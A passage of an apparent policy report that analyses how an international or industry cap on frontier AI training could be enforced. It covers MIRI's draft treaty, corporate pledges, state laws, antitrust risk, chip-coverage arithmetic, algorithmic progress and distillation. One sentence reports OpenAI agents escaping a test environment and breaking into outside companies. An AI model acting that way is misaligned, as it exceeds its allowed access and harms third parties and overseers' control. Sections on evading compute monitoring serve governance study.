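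Denying China chips can work as a bargaining tool only if the United States is willing to stop in return for something. None of the agreements of 2026 traded chips for limits on AI, and Amodei's plan wouldn't either. China might still find that plan attractive, since a country that is behind gains a lot when the leader slows down. But China would have to believe that the United States was slowing down, so it would want inspectors in American data centers, which a coalition built to exclude China has no plans to allow.

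### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, which sets strict limits on AI, around this mutual distrust. They start with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there, and because together the two could attract or pressure nearly every other state. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two, would govern the agreement. It could act only when both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work.

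| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training runs below 10^22 FLOP | Need no approval |
| Connected chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

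The limit for existing models is lower because developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from greatly improving them. The limit on chips is set so that an unmonitored cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Members would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they were.

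The technical body could allow larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, unless the United States or China objected. That would permit a good deal of tool AI.

An American company that wanted to train even a medium-sized model would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and get written approval from a Chinese official. The United States would also give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In return it would get a similar say over Chinese training. China would be able to buy chips from other members, a substantial gain for a country whose AI companies are short of them. Critics can reasonably ask why the side that is ahead should concede so much. The case for the draft is that both sides lose if anyone builds superintelligence, so it will only persuade governments that believe this. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues thought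 neither government was worried enough to agree, and they suggest reaching the full treaty in stages.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing doesn't recognize it as a state and would be unlikely to sign a treaty that treated it as one. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. They think something similar could work for chip factories. A coalition with Taiwan as a founding member would have more trouble bringing China in later.

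### From China to every state

China's consent might still not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. The idea of a worldwide ban dates back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a global moratorium modeled partly on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

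The argument for including China is based on what it can build now, while the argument for including most other states is based on what they might be able to build later. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.4 × 10^24 in six years. About 140 H100s at full speed could do that in four months. A country that poses no danger when the treaty begins could therefore pose a serious one later without buying many more chips.

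Non-members could also host work that members have banned. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in countries with lax rules, and AI developers might do the same. The problem could get worse as more states join, because the last country without limits would be the only place left to avoid them and could charge more for hosting the work. Such a country would still need chips, and members would control nearly all the supply. Research on better algorithms is harder to stop, since much of it needs only skilled people and modest hardware.

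The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has lived with these four exceptions, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft starts from the view that if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe. On that view, even one exception is too many. Someone who fears a gradual loss of control or misuse by criminals could tolerate a few weak outsiders much more easily.

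Even MIRI's draft doesn't depend on every state agreeing. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that stayed out. They would also need permission from the treaty's technical body to sell it ordinary processors made with 28-nanometer or newer methods, which include the chips in modern phones and computers. Economic sanctions and visa bans could follow. With credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A state that withdrew would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them, and would face the same threats afterwards.

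The draft seeks China's consent but relies on denial and force against the rest of the world. This difference makes some sense, because most countries have few advanced chips, can't make their own and have no equivalent of China's rare earths. But some states could resist. An attack on a data center in Russia or India would risk nuclear war, and Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, along with other economically and militarily strong countries, will join only if it serves their interests. More than two governments must therefore probably consent, though far fewer than all the world's governments.

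## The case for binding firms rather than states

Only a few companies train frontier models. They buy their chips from a few other companies or rent them from a few more. Some people therefore think that a restriction needs to bind only these firms, and that most governments don't need to take part. Aguirre comes close to this view by arguing that chipmakers could build legal caps into their hardware. A rule on companies could also take effect sooner than a treaty, and a company that accepts a limit can apply it to its offices in countries that haven't signed any agreement.

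### Which firms matter

| Role | Leading firms | What a rule on them could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta; in China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | The size and pace of training |
| Selling AI chips | Nvidia and AMD; in China, Huawei | Who gets chips, and what features the chips have |
| Renting out computing power | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; in China, Alibaba and Tencent | Who can use chips that belong to someone else |

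In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest AI labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judged in September that Anthropic was ahead of the other three. Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud businesses.

A rule on developers applies directly to training, but only at companies the regulator knows about. A rule on chip sellers and cloud providers could also stop an unknown developer, because it has to get its computing power somewhere.

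### Voluntary pledges

The broadest pledge so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Most of the leading American developers signed, as did Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. According to the UK government, which organized the pledge with South Korea, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies took part.

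Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that twelve of the twenty signatories went on to publish a safety policy. METR's list of these policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories without one by late 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's policy was for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

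None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax, had published the frameworks they promised. The companies that did publish included the largest American developers and probably had far more than 60 percent of the group's computing power. But METR warns that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing its contents. A company can publish a framework on time and still choose a very high threshold, or ignore the threshold when a model crosses it.

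In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance. They included DeepSeek, which hadn't signed in Seoul, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behavior. Neither set of commitments limits how much computing power a company may use or includes a penalty for violations.

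### How a law decides who counts

A law can bind companies that would never volunteer, but only if they fit its definitions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now use nearly the same definitions. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. As the National Law Review explains, SB 53 puts its most demanding duties on large frontier developers.

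These invented cases show how the two tests work together:

| Developer | Above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company whose best model took 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | All |
| New lab with the same model, billions from investors and no sales | Yes | No | The lighter ones |
| Large company whose best model took 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | None |
| Large cloud company that only hosts other developers' models | No | Yes | None |

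The computing test leaves out developers that get good results from less computing. DeepSeek-R1 used about a twenty-fifth of the threshold amount. As algorithms improve, even a leading company might train a frontier model without crossing the threshold. But the total includes computing used for later changes to an existing model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by training one model in stages.

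The revenue test mostly leaves out new labs, because a lab can spend several billion dollars of investors' money on training before it sells anything. New York's original test would have covered such a lab. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state later replaced that test with California's. California had also narrowed its bill to satisfy opponents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the sponsors raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the computing threshold. These changes spared small companies some paperwork, but a restriction on training that used the same definitions would exempt the newcomers most likely to undercut it.

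New York also exempts universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models from the developers the act covers. But both laws apply to frontier models that a company uses only internally, as the consulting firm ML Strategies points out. Covering internal models matters for any restriction on training, because a company could otherwise avoid the restriction by never releasing its strongest model.

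California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days and 72 hours respectively. Neither state's law limits training. A national law could use similar definitions to cap training, and it could apply to foreign companies that sell in the country. It would have little effect on a Chinese developer with no business there.

### Duties on chip sellers and cloud providers

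Governments could also require cloud providers to find out who a customer is and who controls it before renting out a large number of chips, and to refuse anyone the restriction forbids them to serve. The obvious way around this is to use a shell company. A customer could also split its work among several providers, each of which would see only a small job, so a regulator would need reports from all of them.

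A duty to report large training runs is easier to enforce, because cloud providers already have to bill for the computing power. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 10^26 operations. The provider knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but may not know whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training above 10^26 operations, and told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report large runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reports from cloud providers would miss developers that own their data centers, so those developers need to report their own runs.

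Chip sellers can build in a location check of the kind the Chip Security Act would require. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal travels both ways. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is still near the data center that bought it. It doesn't show what the chip is computing, and it doesn't cover older chips without the feature or chips from sellers outside the regime, such as Huawei.

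Customer checks also can't control who uses a model once its developer has published the weights. The companies that a restriction would have to bind disagree less than one might expect about publishing weights. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organized a letter supporting open-weight models, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it. Nvidia has a financial interest in such models because people who run their own need chips.

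### The call for a slowdown

Four days after Huang's letter, employees of the leading developers published a very different one, titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and newer labs such as Thinking Machines. Amodei signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text.

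The letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need, in case one became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they didn't promise to slow down. Their companies could have paused without anybody's permission, but none wanted to do it alone. OpenAI had just shown that a company can stop briefly for its own reasons. Its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced OpenAI to pause its training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

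The heads of the companies went further on September 12. Amodei published the first "pacing" essay that morning, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction. Hassabis added that the details still needed working out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their support for pacing was a bid for regulations that would protect them from competitors.

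The companies did take one step on their own. Anthropic committed to letting in the outside evaluators that Amodei had proposed, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company loses little by doing this even if its rivals refuse. But it would lose a great deal by slowing down alone, so each company wants the others to commit to slowing down first, and such a commitment may be illegal.

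### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint pause could easily count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

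Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal agreement among the developers carries the most risk. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

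Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general, whom federal officials can't stop from suing.

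Four consumers filed the first lawsuit six days after the September statements. In a California federal court, they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his statement that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. These are only allegations, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement. But OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and the plaintiffs can ask about that work too.

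The government could remove some of this risk but has shown little interest in doing so. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). This was his personal opinion, but a later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the administration shares it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

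Most antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted antitrust agencies to issue guidance or review particular plans in advance instead. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC took public comments from February to May 2026 on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, and several comments asked for protection for AI safety work. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of shared testing, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so it probably wouldn't be enough for a joint cap on training.

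Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a specified level of capability. Companies that obey it aren't conspiring, and no company has to trust the others to stop voluntarily. This solves the legal problem but again requires a government to act.

### Newcomers, staff and investors

Even a lawful agreement would be fragile, and more so as more companies joined. Suppose each company has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise for a year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it is about 81 percent for four companies, but only about 36 percent for twenty, the number that signed the Seoul commitments. The real figure for a large group could be lower or higher, because a company is more likely to cheat if it sees a rival cheat, and more likely to keep its promise while all the others keep theirs.

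A small agreement leaves more companies outside it. If the four biggest labs slowed down, Meta, Moonshot or a new lab could catch up and win their customers. Felstead notes that when the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause for six months in 2023, its letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. None could be confident that the others would follow.

Staff can take what they know to a new company. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and California generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. Researchers who disliked a slowdown could leave for a company that hadn't agreed to it. Other researchers can push for a slowdown. The September statements followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI threatens humanity.

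Investors are likely to object to a long slowdown. Altman said in September that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public this year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic was then preparing its own share sale and, as Karpf points out, describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A company that has raised money on such expectations can probably explain a delay of a few months, but it would have much more trouble justifying a permanent cap that its competitors could ignore. A legal limit on all the companies would at least leave its market position unchanged.

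## How much computing power outside the regime is too much

An outsider can break a limit on training only if it can gather enough chips and keep them running for long enough. The number it needs follows from a short formula:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is usually well under 100 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 10^15 operations a second, 40 percent utilization and 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), one H100-equivalent performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A 10^24 FLOP training run in that time takes about 320 of these chips, a 10^26 run about 32,000, and a 10^27 run about 320,000.

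DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek developed into R1, is a useful check on these numbers. Analysts can also estimate training compute from the model itself, by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on. Six is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how the weights should change. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for any one token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for what works out at about 54 days. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would have performed 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 15 percent, which is close enough here and suggests that DeepSeek's real utilization was about 34 percent.

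### The coverage each limit needs

Suppose, purely for illustration, that all the AI chips in the world add up to 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of 20 million | Coverage must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.0016% | 99.9984% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0.016% | 99.984% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.16% | 99.84% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

A regime that covered 99 percent of these chips would leave 200,000 outside, enough for six simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. It could still enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a run of that size would need 320,000 chips, more than outsiders would have. A strict limit is therefore much harder to enforce against outsiders than a loose one. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP requires control of practically every chip, whereas Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP could still be enforced despite a fair amount of smuggling.

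None of these limits could hold if a major power stayed out. If China had a tenth of the 20 million chips, it could train six models of 10^27 FLOP at once. A coalition without China would have to cut China's supply a great deal, even if the coalition held 90 percent of the chips. Binding only the leading developers would leave even more computing power outside the regime, since Epoch AI estimates that together they probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The regime would also have to bind the cloud companies that own much of the rest.

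A government afraid of being overtaken by a rival should compare the rival's computing power with its own, and would find an advantage of 99 to 1 very reassuring. A government afraid that anyone at all will build a certain kind of system should look only at how many chips the rival has. Amodei's argument for export controls is mostly about being overtaken. MIRI's draft treaty is about the system being built at all, so a 99 to 1 advantage would be little comfort to its supporters.

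The table also assumes that outsiders can pool their chips. If a thousand owners had 200 chips each and didn't cooperate, none of them could reach even 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The largest group of uncovered chips that somebody could use together therefore matters more than the total, and it may be much smaller.

Either number will tend to rise. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate and coverage stayed at 99 percent, the 200,000 chips outside the regime would become 1.25 million in two years. Members could slow this growth by making fewer chips, but few of the proposals include this.

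### Better algorithms

The number of chips an outsider needs also falls as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take about 5,300 in a year and 890 in two.

They reached the figure in two steps. First they used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests, to place every model on one scale of capability. Then they separated the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods, using the equation

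*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability extra computing buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models that one developer trains by the same recipe at different sizes share the same *b*, so the differences between them give *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Developers could therefore reach the same capability with e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less computing.

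The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families give different values of *k*. The second Llama family implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, although Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the twentyfold figure. Their full range is 1 to 50. They also get about ninefold when they track the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. Scher and colleagues assume threefold. An older CNAS forecast, which included cheaper hardware, was that the cost of training to a given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year.

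| Yearly gain | Chips needed now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | 32,000 | 11,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 32,000 | 5,400 | 890 | 150 |
| Ninefold | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 44 |

At the sixfold rate, an outsider would need only four chips after five years, which is hard to believe, so the table becomes unreliable if extended very far. But even the first few years are a problem for a restriction meant to last. Suppose the members cut the number of chips outside the regime to a tenth. Outsiders would regain their earlier capability in about 40 months at a twofold yearly gain, 25 months at threefold and only 15 months at sixfold.

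Faster progress makes very long training runs less attractive. An outsider with 8,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP by running them for a year. But if methods improve sixfold a year, any run that would take more than about seven months finishes sooner if the outsider waits for better methods before starting. Members could therefore see an outsider's chips idle or doing harmless work and wrongly conclude that it had no plans for them.

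### Whether progress would continue under a restriction

This all assumes that algorithms would keep improving at their past rate and that small developers would benefit as much as large ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability, and the performance effect is that each developer gets more from the computing power it already has. In an unrestricted market, the leaders also benefit from better methods and have more chips, so they usually reach a new capability first and have some time to prepare before it spreads. A cap on training would remove much of this head start. Members could still adopt better methods, but they couldn't add computing power once they reached the cap, while outsiders kept catching up.

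But outsiders might catch up more slowly than the sixfold figure implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had produced the gains of the past decade. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, all the improvements made training about eight times more efficient, compared with the almost 22 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

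They then trained models of several sizes and found that one change helped larger models much more than smaller ones. This was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, which nearly all leading language models use. They calculated that a later correction to the balance between model size and training data also helps more at large scale. With 10^16 operations, a tiny amount, all the progress since 2012 might add up to only about a twentyfold gain. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the gain is 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

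If most gains depend on scale, a cap on training could slow progress. Developers below the cap would get less out of a new method, and they might never discover some methods, because a method that is excellent at 10^27 FLOP can look useless at 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

This study is the best evidence that a restriction would hold back outsiders' algorithms, but it shows less than it first appears to. The largest model in the experiments had about 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. More importantly, the outsiders a treaty has to worry about have a lot of computing power by the study's standards.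 A group with 320 chips could train with 10^24 FLOP, more than 70 times the 2023 budget at which the estimated gains were so large. It would already have the full benefit of transformers and would miss only future inventions that need even more computing power.

Researchers also disagree about how common such inventions are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible. Ho and colleagues assumed equal gains at every scale because they had too little data to test this assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many gains depend on scale but thinks this barely distorts the progress that AI companies measure. The companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, when their training runs weren't much smaller.

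Developers may instead have found methods suited to large models because they wanted to build large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple formulas for capability. In the usual one, capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so better algorithms always help. In an extreme alternative, capability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If a treaty then holds *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If the second formula were right, a cap on training compute would be very effective. But if researchers choose what to look for, they would respond to a cap by looking for methods that work below it, and the past would be a poor guide to how many they'd find.

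A good method may also stay inside the company that invented it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that secret methods, or ones tailored to a single company's systems, could slow down developers that are catching up. Those developers still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress is shared. A restriction could use this by requiring secrecy, although researchers who change jobs take a lot of knowledge with them.

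How fast algorithms improve also depends on what the restriction limits. Researchers need computing power to try out ideas, and *My picture of the present in AI* lists it alongside labor as an input to algorithmic progress. A cap on the size of a single training run would still let a company use all its chips for thousands of smaller experiments. MIRI's proposed ban on research toward superintelligence partly addresses this. A restriction seems likely to slow progress but not to stop it. Even if efficiency only doubles each year, the 32,000 chips needed at first would fall to 4,000 in three years, so members should plan to tighten their limit regularly.

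### How a threshold goes out of date

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law or regulation. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP, as did the AI Diffusion Rule. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, in its own projection, says regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

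A reporting threshold meant to catch only the few most advanced models should rise as those models grow. A ban's threshold has to fall as training methods improve. If 10^26 FLOP marks a dangerous capability today and methods improve sixfold a year, the same capability will take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years, and the ban must cover training at that level to keep the capability out of reach. Lawmakers who borrow a threshold from a reporting law for use in a ban should therefore expect pressure to raise it, which would weaken the ban.

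A disclosure from Anthropic on December 4, 2026, suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations is already too high for a ban. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that these include models that set performance records. The count covers reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic.

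Most people had expected larger numbers. In early 2025 Anthropic said, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOPs model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times the threshold, so the rule would burden small developers. Most of the year's Claude models actually took less than ten times the threshold.

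So a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of what one of the leading AI companies released in 2026. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would have allowed it by a wider margin. This matters less for the California and New York laws, because they cover a developer once it trains a single model above their threshold, and Anthropic may well have done so.

The disclosure also changes the number of chips an outsider needs. Suppose a model near the frontier took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the formula above, an outsider with the same methods could train it in 90 days with about 10,000 chips, a third of what 10^26 FLOP would require. backslashN calls this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Some of those plans would let everyone publish better algorithms, assuming that inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them dangerously.

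Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, is less alarmed, because "most" of the Claude models may not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the largest, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that newer methods could now match it with about 10^26. If dangerous capabilities appear only in models at least that strong, an outsider would still need tens of thousands of chips. These are one person's guesses, but Nesov is right that the computing power needed for the first dangerous model matters more than the amount needed for a typical one. Nobody knows that threshold, so a cautious treaty would set its limit far below it, and coverage would then have to be nearly complete.

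### Measuring something other than computing

Since computing power is a rough guide to capability, a treaty could try to limit capability more directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Unlike a count of operations, this measure reflects improvements in algorithms.

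Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in reply but sees serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit, because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI considered the enormous GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Companies under a limit on loss could do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns might create its own safety problems.

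Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI already does. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. For companies that have agreed to a restriction, this is probably better than counting operations, but it can't be used on outsiders, who won't let the evaluators in. Members can at least estimate how many chips an outsider has bought, so they will need computing thresholds for outsiders even if they adopt something better for themselves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already recommended using thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, but members may have no way to examine an outsider's models more closely.

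### Learning from a stronger model

An outsider with too few chips to train a powerful model from scratch can distill a better model, whose developer has already done most of the computing. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the size of the final training run is a poor measure of the computing that went into such a model. The table of yearly gains therefore doesn't include the computing that outsiders save by distillation.

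This can save a very large amount of computing power. Suppose an outsider downloads an open-weight model with 32 billion weights and trains it further on 10 billion tokens written by a stronger model. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and then by six, as before, gives about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which one server with eight H100s could perform in a week. In January 2025, DeepSeek similarly improved open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which its own models had produced.

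No coverage of chips could prevent someone from training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Even MIRI's draft, the strictest of the proposals, requires no approval for training below 10^22 FLOP. Members would have to control access to the stronger model instead, by checking who its customers are and looking for accounts that collect answers in bulk. Neither check is possible once the stronger model's weights are public.

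Distillation still helps outsiders catch up more than it helps them get ahead. A student model usually learns to imitate its teacher on the kinds of questions the outsider asked, and may be much weaker elsewhere. If all members obeyed a cap, their best models would stop at the cap, and outsiders who copied them would need another way to exceed it. The danger is greater under a looser regime in which members keep very powerful models for approved uses and sell access to them, because any outsider could try to distill those models.

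### Training across many sites

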